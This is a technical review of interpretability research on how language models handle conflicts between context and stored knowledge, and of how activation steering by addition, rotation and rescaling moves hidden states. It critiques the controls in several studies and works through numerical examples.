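### Conflict signals in the middle layers

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect whether a conflict existed and which source the model's answer would follow. They used NQSwap, which pairs questions with passages edited by Longpre and colleagues. The probes' input was the state of Llama-3-8B at the last position, just before the model began its answer.

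The conflict probe performed at chance in the early layers. It began to improve around layer 8 and reached about 90 per cent accuracy at layer 14, then declined slightly. After layer 14, the attention and MLP outputs were less informative than the hidden state, which suggests that later layers mostly carried the signal forward without adding to it. The probe for the winning source was most accurate at layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model detects the conflict first and then selects a source. This order is plausible, but a probe is most accurate where a linear classifier can read the information most easily, and the network may use that information earlier or later.

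The mismatches that Xie and colleagues suspected in such passages are a problem here too, because a probe could learn to recognise them without using the model's stored knowledge. Testing the same probe on edited passages about facts the model never learned would help show whether this happens, since any conflict it detected there would be a result of the editing.

The researchers also compared hidden states when the model followed the context with those when it kept the stored answer. From about layer 20 to layer 30, the states in the first group were more concentrated, meaning that a few coordinates accounted for more of their norm. The researchers call this skewness, but their three measures (kurtosis, the Hoyer measure and the Gini index) measure concentration. For example, the states (3, −3, 3, −3) and (6, 0, 0, 0) both have norm 6, but the second is far more concentrated. Multiplying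 a state by a positive number changes none of the three measures, so the finding doesn't show whether the norm differs between the two groups.

### Sparse features that affect the choice of source

The same group's follow-up, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2025), used sparse autoencoders to both read and change hidden states. These networks are trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. For Llama-3-8B, the dictionary held 131,072 features, 32 times the number of coordinates in a hidden state.

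They repeated the conflict probing on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with no question appearing in both the training and the test data, and again found the strongest signal in the middle layers. They then grouped the contradicting cases by whether the model answered from the context or from its stored knowledge, and picked the features whose activations were most informative about which source it used. To make the model use its stored knowledge, they subtracted features associated with following the context and added features associated with keeping the stored answer. They reversed the edit to make the model follow the context.

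On NQSwap, editing the selected features towards stored knowledge raised the share of cases in which Llama-3-8B gave the stored answer from 26.6 to 47.5 per cent. The opposite edit raised the share in which it gave the context's answer from 42.7 to 77.7 per cent. A plain steering vector reached 37.9 per cent for the stored answer and 51.9 per cent for the context's answer. The selected features therefore affect which source the model uses, which a probe alone could not show.

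Another result complicates the idea that context only covers up a stored answer. When the researchers removed the features for the unwanted source without adding any others, the model never gave either answer correctly. If the stored answer had still been there, removing the context features might have revealed it. But the edit may have damaged the hidden state, so this is only weak evidence that the stored answer was gone.

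After an edit at layer 15 towards stored knowledge, the conflict probe's performance fell at once, which the researchers describe as the conflict signal fading, even though the passage in the prompt still contradicted the stored answer. A probe that detected only the contradiction should have kept detecting it. This one probably also detects whether the model is about to follow the contradicting passage, so its high accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model recognises a conflict as such.

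### Conflicts between passages

Yang and colleagues looked for signs of conflict between passages in the same prompt, which need not involve the model's stored knowledge. They divided the conflicts into six types, including false evidence, claims that were true at different times, and different people with the same name. They trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated the main analyses on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

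The probes scored above 0.85 on held-out prompt pairs for most types of conflict in the middle to late layers of Llama (0.5 is guessing). Conflicts about time and shared names became detectable earliest, and false evidence and conflicts that required inference became detectable later. Each type had between 787 and 1,020 pairs of prompts.

They made the consistent prompt in each pair by removing the passages that caused the conflict, which weakens the result. The consistent prompt was therefore usually shorter, with fewer passages, and the probe could have used that difference instead of the conflict. GPT-5 had written the conflicting passages for part of the false evidence, so removing them also removed its writing style. A better control would replace each removed passage with an agreeing one of the same length.

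One of their comparisons suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. Probes detected opposing viewpoints well when passages stated them outright, but performed close to chance on news articles that differed only in emphasis and framing. The consistent versions of the news prompts also had articles removed, so the large difference in length should have made them easy to recognise. The result also shows a practical limitation of the probes, because a detector would be most useful for subtle disagreement.

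Yang and colleagues also measured whether conflict spreads the hidden states over more directions. They collected the states for all prompts of one type at one layer, subtracted the average state, and calculated how much of the remaining variation lay along the ten most important directions:

energy ratio = (σ₁² + … + σ₁₀²) / (sum of all σᵢ²)

Each σᵢ² measures the variation along one direction. A higher ratio for conflicting prompts than for consistent ones means that the states for conflicting prompts vary along fewer directions. The ratio was higher for conflicts over time and lower for shared names and for answers at different levels of detail. It hardly differed for false evidence and inferential conflicts.

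These spectral results describe a collection of prompts and don't measure the displacement in any one of them. Subtracting the average also removes any shift that all the conflicting prompts share. If every false passage added the same vector to the state, the energy ratio would stay the same even though a probe could detect the shift perfectly. That may be why probes detected false evidence easily while its energy ratio hardly changed. Spectral energy therefore looks like a poor detector of the false-sentence conflicts studied in most other work.

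A third measurement comes closer to predicting which passage will dominate the answer. The researchers ran each passage alone, averaged the resulting states, and compared that average with the state for the combined prompt. In every layer, the combined state leaned towards the first passage. That passage also influenced the answers most, accounting for 69 per cent of the measured contribution in Llama's answers about shared names. After the researchers shuffled the passages, whichever came first still accounted for 59 per cent, so the lean reflects position at least as much as content. The lean shows which passage dominates an answer, but even a model that drew evenly on all its passages might not use their claims in further inference.

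### Conflict as competing attractors

Liang and colleagues describe a conflict as competition between attractors. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. Those starting points form the attractor's basin. In this account, training creates a lasting basin for each memorised fact, and context temporarily pulls the model's state away from it. When a model invents an answer about something it never learned, its state has no basin to enter.

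They estimated each basin's centre by averaging the final-layer states for one entity over several wordings of the question. For a new prompt, they took the state just before the model wrote the first digit and measured its distance to the nearest centre.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Average distance | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised entity, familiar wording | 100% | 22.0 | 0.000 |
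| Memorised entity, new wording | 100% | 34.9 | 0.000 |
| Memorised entity, conflicting code in the prompt | 32% | 102.2 | 0.111 |
| Unknown entity | 0% | 133.1 | 0.382 |
| Unknown entity, code in the prompt | 0% | 149.8 | 0.486 |

Distance separated the memorised entities from the unknown ones perfectly when the prompt contained no code. It also separated right from wrong answers perfectly on 196 ordinary factual questions, which the model answered without an adapter. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the score fell to 0.86. These tests concern whether the model has learned a fact, not whether the prompt contradicts it.

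In the conflict trials, distance was much worse at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, scoring below 0.75, although the nearest centre belonged to the right entity 96 per cent of the time. The first state therefore showed which entity the question was about but only roughly predicted which code the model would give. The greater distance in conflict trials isn't clear evidence of conflict, because any added text might move the state. A prompt containing the correct code would have been a useful comparison, but the researchers did not include one in this part of the analysis. Plain distance also mixes changes in the state's direction with changes in its length.

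The evidence for actual basins is weaker than the name suggests. Liang and colleagues added random noise to the input vectors and found that codes learned in many wordings were more robust to it than codes learned in one. At a noise level of 1 per cent, the error rates were about 6 per cent for many wordings and 91 per cent for one. The noise was larger than that level suggests, because the researchers applied it separately to each of 2,048 coordinates. By their formula, its total length was about 45 per cent of the input vector's. That is considerable robustness, but many functions give the same output for slightly different inputs without having attractors. A stricter test would check whether states that start apart move closer together as the computation proceeds.

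Liang and colleagues argue that the outcome of a conflict depends on the whole sequence of digits. As the model wrote each digit, they compared its hidden state with two references, one from a run that recalled the memorised code and one from a run that followed the prompt. When the model had learned a code in a single wording, the state started nearer the memory reference but was nearer the prompt reference by the fourth or fifth digit. When it had learned a code in many wordings, the state stayed nearer the memory reference.

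With codes learned in many wordings, the state stayed on the memory side even as the model's accuracy on the memorised digits fell from about 77 per cent at the first digit to near chance at the last. The choice of references may explain this mismatch. Liang and colleagues switched the adapter off to obtain the prompt reference but left it on for the conflict run. Any general effect of the adapter on the states would therefore make the conflict run look closer to memory, whichever digits the model wrote.

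## How steering by addition, rotation and rescaling moves activations

A steering vector lets researchers choose how to move a hidden state, so they can change the state's direction and length separately and compare the effects. In experiments on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, direction carried nearly all the information about the concept. Length mattered little at moderate steering strengths, but at high strengths, keeping a state at its original length damaged the model's general language ability more than letting it grow slightly.

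### From contrasting examples to a steering vector

Suppose researchers want a model to answer more truthfully. They collect questions that each have a true and a false answer, run the model on both versions, and record the hidden state at one position in one layer. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, use the last token of the question and answer together. The steering vector is the difference between the two average states, scaled to length 1:

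s = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Here μ₊ is the average state for the true answers and μ₋ the average for the false ones. The answers in a pair also differ in wording and subject, but averaging over many pairs largely cancels these differences. Consistent differences remain, so if the true answers in the data are usually longer or more cautious, s will partly represent length or caution.

The vector that best detects a concept may not be the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the best directions for probing and steering truthfulness differed in a Llama model.

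### Addition changes angle and length together

Let r be the length of a hidden state h, and c the cosine of the angle between h and s. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, call c the concept score. The component of h along s is rc. Adding α times s raises that component to rc + α and leaves the rest of the state, at right angles to s, as it was. The new length and concept score are

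‖h + αs‖ = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

c(new) = (rc + α) / ‖h + αs‖

A positive α always turns the state towards s, though never all the way. It also lengthens any state whose concept score is zero or positive. If the state points away from s, a small α shortens it. The same α has different effects on different tokens because r and c vary between them.

Vu and Nguyen show that addition followed by normalisation is equivalent to a rotation of less than 180 degrees in the plane that contains h and s. Another common method, directional ablation, removes the component of h along s. After normalisation, this is equivalent to rotating h to 90 degrees from s.

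### Four operations on two states

To write the other operations, let v be the unit vector along the part of h orthogonal to s. Let γ be the concept score the researcher wants and β a scaling factor for the length.

- Addition: h′ = h + αs
- Addition with rescaling: h′ = r (h + αs) / ‖h + αs‖
- Rotation to a fixed angle: h′ = r (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)
- Rotation with a chosen norm: h′ = βr (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

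In the following example, the first coordinate runs along s and the second along v. State A is (2.8, 9.6), and state B has the same direction and twice the length. The settings are α = 10, γ = 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) and β = 1.2.

| Operation | State A | Length of A | Angle of A to s | State B | Length of B | Angle of B to s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.8, 9.6) | 10 | 74° | (5.6, 19.2) | 20 | 74° |
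| Addition | (12.8, 9.6) | 16 | 37° | (15.6, 19.2) | 24.7 | 51° |
| Addition with rescaling | (8, 6) | 10 | 37° | (12.6, 15.5) | 20 | 51° |
| Rotation to a fixed angle | (8, 6) | 10 | 37° | (16, 12) | 20 | 37° |
| Rotation with a chosen norm | (9.6, 7.2) | 12 | 37° | (19.2, 14.4) | 24 | 37° |

Rescaled addition and rotation give the same result for state A but not for state B. B is longer, so the same addition turns it through a smaller angle. Rescaling then restores B's original length but doesn't change its angle.

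A drawback of rotation is that it reduces the second coordinate of state A from 9.6 to 6, while addition leaves it unchanged. In a real state, the part at right angles to s holds everything else the model has computed at that position, such as the subject of the sentence and the grammar of the next word.

Addition can also reach the same angle for every token if the strength varies from token to token:

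α = r (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

This gives 10 for state A and 20 for state B. Aparin and Gaintseva call the method matched addition. Its result points in the same direction as the rotated state, but its length differs by a factor of √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²), which is 1.6 here.

Rotation has variants too. One turns every state by the same number of degrees instead of to the same final angle. You and colleagues turn each state by a fraction t of its angle θ to s, using a formula from computer animation:

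h′ = r [sin((1 − t)θ) h/r + sin(tθ) s] / sin θ

With t = 0.5, state A moves from 74 degrees to 37 degrees and ends at (8, 6) again.

### The case for preserving the norm

Vu and Nguyen argue that a layer responds to the direction of the hidden state, because RMSNorm first removes the state's length. A rotation angle also has the same meaning in every layer, whereas the strength of an added vector needs separate tuning for each layer.

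However, because RMSNorm removes differences in length before the next layer receives the state, a longer state does no immediate harm. Length in the residual stream matters only because later layers add their updates to the unnormalised state. Vu and Nguyen avoid this issue by rotating the normalised copy that each layer receives. Changing the length of that copy would directly change the layer's computation, so preserving the norm is better justified in their method than in methods that edit the residual stream.

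You et al., who edit the residual stream, found that the average lengths of its states for true and false answers differed by less than 1 per cent in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They conclude that the information about truth must be in the direction of the states. This is reasonable as far as averages go, but similar average lengths don't show that changing the length would harm the model.

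Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, argue that changes in length accumulate over layers and push states outside the model's usual range. They also claim that Vu and Nguyen's formula does not preserve length, but this appears to be mistaken. The formula replaces the part of the state that lies in a chosen plane with a vector of equal length at a chosen angle in the same plane. If the plane consists of the first two coordinates, a target angle of zero changes the state (3, 4, 12) to (5, 0, 12), and both have length 13. Dang and Ngo treat a target angle of zero as "no change", but it means aligning the part in the plane with the first axis.

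Their own method rotates every state by the same angle and acts only in layers where the average states for the two kinds of example lie on opposite sides of zero along the steering direction. It did better than Vu and Nguyen's method in tests on refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests. Both formulas preserve the norm, so something else must explain the improvement, perhaps the choice of layers.

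Rotation can make a model incoherent even though it preserves the norm. Vu and Nguyen found that two 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text when every activation was rotated, while models of 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at all angles. Rotating only the activations that already pointed partly towards the refusal direction greatly reduced the incoherence.

### Rotation and truthful answers

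You et al. tested their method on TruthfulQA. In the multiple-choice version, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 34.2 per cent without steering, 36.0 per cent with addition and 50.0 per cent with rotation. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 35.9, 40.2 and 48.7 per cent.

You and colleagues used trained judge models to score free-form answers for truthfulness and informativeness, then multiplied the two scores. They included informativeness because a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer. In Qwen, the product was 74.4 without steering, 68.0 with addition and 77.8 with rotation. In Llama, it was 48.2, 49.7 and 54.6. Addition did slightly better than no steering in Llama, although they write that it consistently lowered this score.

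The comparison doesn't isolate the norm, because their method also includes a gate. The gate leaves a state unchanged if it already leans towards the truthful direction, and turns it further the more it leans the other way, whereas plain addition moves every state by the same amount. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* warns that its own results with gated rotation also mix the effect of the geometry with that of the gate.

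In some tests without the gate, You et al. compared rotation with addition at settings that reduced the effective rank of the states (roughly, the number of directions they use) by the same amount. Rotation gave 8 to 10 per cent higher multiple-choice accuracy in Llama. This is fairer evidence for rotation than the gated tests, but the two methods still differ in how much they turn each token's activation, so the advantage may not come from preserving the norm.

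A sweep over rotation strengths in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with the gate's threshold fixed, shows what a constant norm does not protect.

| Rotation strength | Multiple choice, true answer preferred | Judged truthful | Judged informative | Product of the two judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% | 36.2 |
| 0.4 | 32.4% | 48.8% | 96.5% | 47.1 |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 59.2% | 91.7% | 54.3 |
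| 0.6 | 37.1% | 75.4% | 71.6% | 54.0 |
| 0.8 | 44.4% | 93.6% | 25.3% | 23.7 |
| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% | 11.4 |

At full strength, nearly every answer was truthful but few were informative, even though the operation kept every steered state vector at its original length. The multiple-choice score kept rising despite the uninformative answers, so someone relying on that score alone would have chosen the strongest setting.

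### Direction and length in seven models

Aparin and Gaintseva set out to separate the effects of angle and length. They tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets: TruthfulQA, SST-2 and IMDB (film reviews labelled by sentiment), and CivilComments (online comments labelled for toxicity).

They first trained three kinds of linear probe for each model and dataset: one on the raw states, one on the states scaled to length 1, and one on the lengths alone. For SST-2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the accuracies were 92.5, 92.4 and 53.4 per cent, respectively. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, removing the length never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. Probes trained only on the lengths scored between 45 and 58 per cent, close to guessing.

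The match between raw and normalised states is less surprising in the Llama and Qwen models because their states at the last prompt token all had similar lengths, so scaling them to length 1 hardly changed the data. The result also held in Gemma-2-9B, which is a harder test because its lengths varied far more. But Gemma's probes reached only 58 to 75 per cent accuracy to begin with, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

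The next table shows how much the lengths varied at the layer where Aparin and Gaintseva steered. Each figure is the standard deviation of the length divided by its mean, averaged over ten collections of text.

| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 220.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
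| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |

The figure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is 140.0 per cent over all prompt tokens, against 8.0 per cent for the last token alone. The main reason is that the first token in Llama and Qwen models has an unusually long state. Aparin and Gaintseva describe this token as an attention sink, a position that receives a lot of attention whatever the text. They suspect that Gemma varies more because it also normalises the output of each attention layer and MLP, but they did not test this.

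Because of these differences, a value of α that turns a typical Gemma state by the intended angle under plain addition turns a much shorter state too far and a much longer one too little. The same α would barely turn the long first state in Llama or Qwen, whereas a rotation to a fixed angle turns that state as far as any other.

### Six ways of steering

Aparin and Gaintseva compared six operations using the same steering vectors. They steered every token position in one layer, three quarters of the way through each network.

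| Operation | Keeps the original length | Sets the same concept score for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | No | No |
| Addition with rescaling | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a fixed angle | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed number of degrees | Yes | No |
| Rotation with a chosen norm | No, except at β = 1 | Yes |

For operations that don't set each token's score, they adjusted the strength until the average score matched the target. They measured side effects by perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. If it doubles, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the actual next tokens halves. They also tested general knowledge with 300 MMLU questions.

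Rotation to a fixed angle and matched addition give an activation the same direction, but only rotation keeps its original length, so any difference in their effects comes from length. The two methods performed alike at low target scores. At high target scores, which require stronger steering, their average effects on the intended behaviour were similar, but rotation raised perplexity much more and usually lowered MMLU accuracy more.

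Plain addition and rescaled addition also share a direction and differ only in length, but they performed almost the same at every strength. Length mattered a great deal in the other pair of methods, possibly because rotation to a fixed angle had already damaged the model badly at high scores, so a change of length had more damage to repair.

Rotation by a fixed number of degrees was much more harmful at high scores than rescaled addition, although both preserve the norm. The two methods distribute the turning differently across tokens. One possible cause of the extra harm is that rotation turns the first token's hidden state, which has a large norm, by the full angle, while rescaled addition barely turns it. The study did not test this explanation.

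### The effect of a 20 per cent longer state

The most direct test held the angle fixed and changed only β. The table gives average perplexity relative to the unsteered model, and the average change in the task score in percentage points.

| Target concept score (angle) | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1.0 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
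| 0.1 (84°) | 1.10× | 1.10× | 1.11× | 1.12× | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 (73°) | 1.76× | 1.71× | 1.69× | 1.69× | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 (60°) | 9.82× | 7.98× | 6.88× | 6.21× | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 (46°) | 262.5× | 151.8× | 107.2× | 83.5× | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At a target score of 0.7, making the state 20 per cent longer lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. The task score varied by at most 2.49 points across the four values of β. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that angle controls the concept and length controls stability.

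The improvement comes at an impractical setting. Even with the longer state, perplexity was more than 80 times its normal level, and the task gain was smaller than at a score of 0.3. At 0.3, the model gained about 6 points while perplexity rose by 70 per cent, and length made almost no difference. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 added about a point on the task and roughly quadrupled perplexity. Length helps mainly in that range, where a 20 per cent longer state lowered perplexity by 22 per cent.

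The claim that length leaves the task score almost unchanged also depends on the comparison. A spread of 2.49 points is small on a 100-point scale, but at a score of 0.7 the gain roughly doubles, from 2.34 points at β = 0.9 to 4.83 at β = 1.2.

Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, was more sensitive than average. At a score of 0.7, its perplexity rose 453-fold with the original length and 282-fold with the longer state. Large values like these pull up the averages in the table. The longest state tested (β = 1.2) raised perplexity the least in every run at that score, so the best length may be even greater.

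### Limits of steering one layer

All these results come from one layer per model, such as layer 24 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of layer matters because an activation's length affects the output only through later layers.

Suppose the steered state is x and the next layer adds an update u. If the state is 1.2x instead, u stays the same and the sum is

1.2x + u = 1.2 (x + u/1.2)

which has the same direction as x + u/1.2. The same reasoning applies to every later layer. Lengthening the state by 20 per cent is therefore equivalent to keeping its length and shrinking every later update at that position by one sixth. After a layer three quarters of the way through, only a quarter of the updates remain to shrink. Steering near the start would affect many more, including those that retrieve the facts needed for an answer, and a longer state might then do harm.

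The number of steered layers can also affect the results. In a separate test by You and colleagues, Llama's combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 52.2 with one steered layer to 74.4 with three, then fell to 70.6 with four.

Aparin and Gaintseva acknowledge the single layer, the narrow range of concepts and the single method for computing the steering vector as limitations. They also used one random seed and two splits of the data.

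### The capacity hypothesis

Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that a state's length partly determines how much information it can hold. If so, strongly rotating a state while keeping its length fixed would leave less room for everything except the steered concept, and lengthening the state would restore some of that room. They did not test this directly.

The geometry partly explains this. If a state starts at right angles to s, rotating it to a score of 0.7 shrinks the component perpendicular to s to 71 per cent of its original length. Lengthening the rotated state by 20 per cent brings that component back to 86 per cent. Matched addition leaves it unchanged.

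Another of their experiments confirms that the rest of the state matters. They turned that part by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, while keeping the concept score and total length fixed. Perplexity rose by 22 to 23 per cent on average, and by more when the turn was towards directions in which the states vary a lot.

However, a longer state contains the concept and everything else in the same proportions. After normalisation, the next layer reads exactly the same vector, so the extra length can't make more room for other information. It only reduces the relative weight of later updates. A simpler explanation is that later layers compute poor updates from a heavily rotated state, and reducing the relative weight of those updates limits the damage. If capacity were redefined as the state's size relative to later updates, the hypothesis would be much the same as this explanation.

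Plain and rescaled addition performed similarly, which also fits poorly with the hypothesis. Rescaling shrinks the rest of the state, so under the hypothesis it should have noticeably hurt performance at high strengths.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by rotating a model's activations while keeping their original length, then replacing the later layers' updates with those from an unsteered run. If perplexity returned almost to normal, the poor updates would be the main cause, but if it stayed high, the rotation itself would have removed information that the output depends on.

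### Norm preservation as a design choice

Activation lengths grow through the network, differ between tokens, and in Gemma vary by about half their average even at the same position in the prompt. Zhang and Lin also found that false context changed them slightly. These experiments therefore give no evidence that activations keep a constant length.

Preserving the norm during steering is optional but often convenient, because it leaves only the angle to set, and an angle has the same meaning whatever the state's norm. In Aparin and Gaintseva's tests, preserving the norm had almost no disadvantage up to a concept score of about 0.3. From 0.5 upwards, a larger norm was usually better.

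When a norm-preserving steering method succeeds, it shows that changing an activation's direction is enough to alter the answer. A contradicting prompt may change activations in a different way, so the method's success is not evidence that the prompt works by pure rotation.

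## The same fact supplied by prompt, by weights and by steering vector

Zhang and Lin interpret a rotated hidden state as a sign that a model is only simulating the adoption of a claim. If they are right, a fact supplied through the weights should move the hidden state differently from a fact in the prompt. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes in one model. In both, most of the effect came from the part of the displacement at right angles to the original state. However, the model combined a fact from the prompt with one from its training about four times in five, but almost never did so with a fact supplied through the weights.

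### Writing a fact into the weights

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights by further training on examples. LoRA, a cheaper version, keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains only a small addition to it, the adapter:

W(new) = W + k BA

Here k is a fixed scale, B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The product BA has the same shape as W but far fewer free parameters.

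A hypernetwork is a second neural network that reads a text and outputs the matrices A and B for the first model, usually in less than a second, so the first model doesn't have to be trained on each new document. *SHINE* (2026) describes one such system. Zheng and colleagues used it with Qwen3-8B, which let them give the model a sentence either in the prompt or as an adapter generated from it.

### Three answers to one question

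Zheng and colleagues kept only questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly unaided. For each question, DeepSeek-V4 wrote two different false statements. One went into the prompt and the other into the adapter, which gave 3,268 three-way conflicts. For example, the model had learned that the Amos Anderson Art Museum is in Finland. When the prompt placed it in Singapore and the adapter placed it in Brazil, the model answered "Brazil".

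The table shows how often each source determined the answer. The last column gives the average probability that the model assigned to the first token of its correct answer when given neither false statement.

| Source of the answer | Share of answers | Average probability of the stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 57.10% | 0.842 |
| Adapter | 27.20% | 0.885 |
| Base model | 8.75% | 0.962 |
| None of the three | 6.95% | 0.894 |

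The model kept its stored answer mainly when it had been almost certain of it.

Zheng and colleagues swapped the two statements in every conflict and reran the test to check whether answers had followed the prompt more often because its false statements were more believable than the adapter's. The totals barely changed. Answers following the prompt fell from 1,866 to 1,786, and answers following the adapter rose from 889 to 989.

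| Source followed before the swap | Same source afterwards, so a new answer | Same statement afterwards, so a new source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 70.69% | 21.86% |
| Adapter | 46.34% | 40.27% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model's choice depends more on where a statement appears than on what it contains. This is clearly true of the answers that first followed the prompt. For answers that first followed the adapter, location leads content by only six percentage points, so content mattered nearly as much. Plausibility may be one reason content mattered. In another conflict, the prompt put Saudi Arabia in Antarctica and the adapter put it in Europe, and the model answered "Europe".

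### Injecting each part of the displacement

Zheng and colleagues ran each question twice, first without a false statement and then with one supplied by prompt, weights or steering vector. The displacement Δ is the change from the hidden state in the first run, h, to the hidden state in the second. They split Δ into a radial part, (Δ · h / ‖h‖²) h, and an orthogonal part, the remainder.

They then returned to the run without the false statement, added one of the two parts to the hidden state at one layer, and recorded how much the probability of the false answer rose. They did this at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of the question's subject, where earlier research had found that part of factual recall takes place.

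Unlike most experiments with false sentences, the adapter version uses exactly the same prompt tokens in both runs, so extra length can't explain the displacement.

At the last position, the orthogonal part of the adapter's displacement strongly and consistently raised the probability of the adapter's answer, and the effect rose steeply in the middle-to-late layers. The radial part had a much smaller effect at nearly every layer. Both parts had weak effects at the subject's last token. Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the false statement in the prompt and again attribute the effect mainly to the orthogonal part. They conclude that the adapter shifts the state in a new direction rather than merely strengthening what the state already contains.

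### Why normalisation favours this result

Adding the radial part only rescales the state. Rescaling can't change the answer after the last layer, and in earlier layers it changes only how much later updates count. The radial part adds no information about Brazil, so whatever made this position favour "Brazil" over "Finland" must be in the orthogonal part.

The experiment confirms that the displacement affects the answer, but the orthogonal part should dominate any effective change, including one that reflects integration. The increase with depth also partly results from the method, because a state from a later layer already contains more of the computation that led to the false answer, and fewer layers remain to alter it.

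Injecting the parts separately can also hide an interaction between them. Suppose the original state is (10, 0) and Δ is (−5, 5). The radial part alone gives (5, 0), which is no turn. The orthogonal part alone gives (10, 5), a turn of 27 degrees. Together they give (5, 5), a turn of 45 degrees. A radial part that doesn't change the state's direction by itself can therefore make the orthogonal part turn the state much further.

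Zheng and colleagues don't report the angle between the prompt's displacement and the adapter's, which would be a better test of whether the two routes act alike. Both displacements could be at right angles to the original state and also to each other.

### Steering towards a source

Zheng and colleagues next turned the displacements into steering vectors. For each route, they averaged the orthogonal parts over 1,000 conflicts at the last position. They then chose the layer where adding this average most raised the probability of that route's answers, excluding the last three layers, where steering badly disrupted the output. They tested the vectors at strengths from −3 to 3 on 100 new three-way conflicts. Adding more of the adapter's vector shifted probability from the prompt's answer to the adapter's, while adding more of the prompt's vector shifted it toward the prompt's answer.

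The 1,000 conflicts involve different countries, professions and companies, so averaging over them should mostly cancel the individual answers. The resulting vector can't supply a fact such as a museum being in Brazil. It seems to change which of two available statements the model uses, much as Zhao, Devoto and colleagues did by editing sparse features. The statements themselves still have to come from the prompt or the adapter.

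Part of the adapter's average displacement vector may come from attaching any SHINE adapter, whatever the document, rather than from the conflict. *Latent Merger* (2026) reports that adapters that hypernetworks generate for different documents resemble one another more than fine-tuned adapters do, and that those from SHINE form a particularly tight cluster. A vector averaged over adapters for unrelated documents would have been a useful control.

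### Combining two facts

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the model could combine facts from two sources, because reasoning with a false answer requires more than repeating it. One question was "Which record concerns only the capital of Cuba?" The model had learned in training that the capital is Havana, and the adapter supplied the invented fact that the Pruthglyth Dossier has Havana as its sole focus. The model stopped after the first step and answered "Havana" instead of naming the dossier.

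A correct final answer does not guarantee that a model combined the facts. Suppose the adapter supplies the fact that a manuscript is kept in a particular archive, and the prompt names the archive's curator. If the prompt mentions only one curator, the model can correctly answer who curates the archive that holds the manuscript without using the manuscript's location. To detect such shortcuts, Zheng and colleagues added a second chain with the same relations but different names, and asked about each chain in turn. A model that follows the links should give a different answer for each chain.

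The table gives results for both versions of the test. The single-chain version used 800 pairs of facts for each order of sources. The two-chain figures are averages over the two questions.

| First fact | Second fact | One chain: correct | One chain: stopped after first fact | Two chains: correct | Two chains: other chain's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Prompt | 80.12% | 5.75% | 81.3% | 4.8% |
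| Prompt | Base model | 83.00% | 0.00% | 63.2% | 0.2% |
| Base model | Adapter | 3.12% | 95.00% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Adapter | Base model | 0.25% | 97.00% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96.38% | 1.00% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55.25% | 5.88% | 14.7% | 3.9% |

The model combined stored facts with facts from the prompt in either order, and the second chain rarely led it to a wrong answer. It almost never combined stored facts with facts from the adapter.

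The model failed in different ways depending on whether the base model or the adapter supplied the first fact. When the base model supplied it, the model usually stopped at the intermediate name from the correct chain, so it had recalled the base model's fact but had not gone on to the adapter's. When the adapter supplied it, the model gave the intermediate names from the two chains about equally often. The adapter seems to have made the model respond to the relation in the question regardless of which record the question was about.

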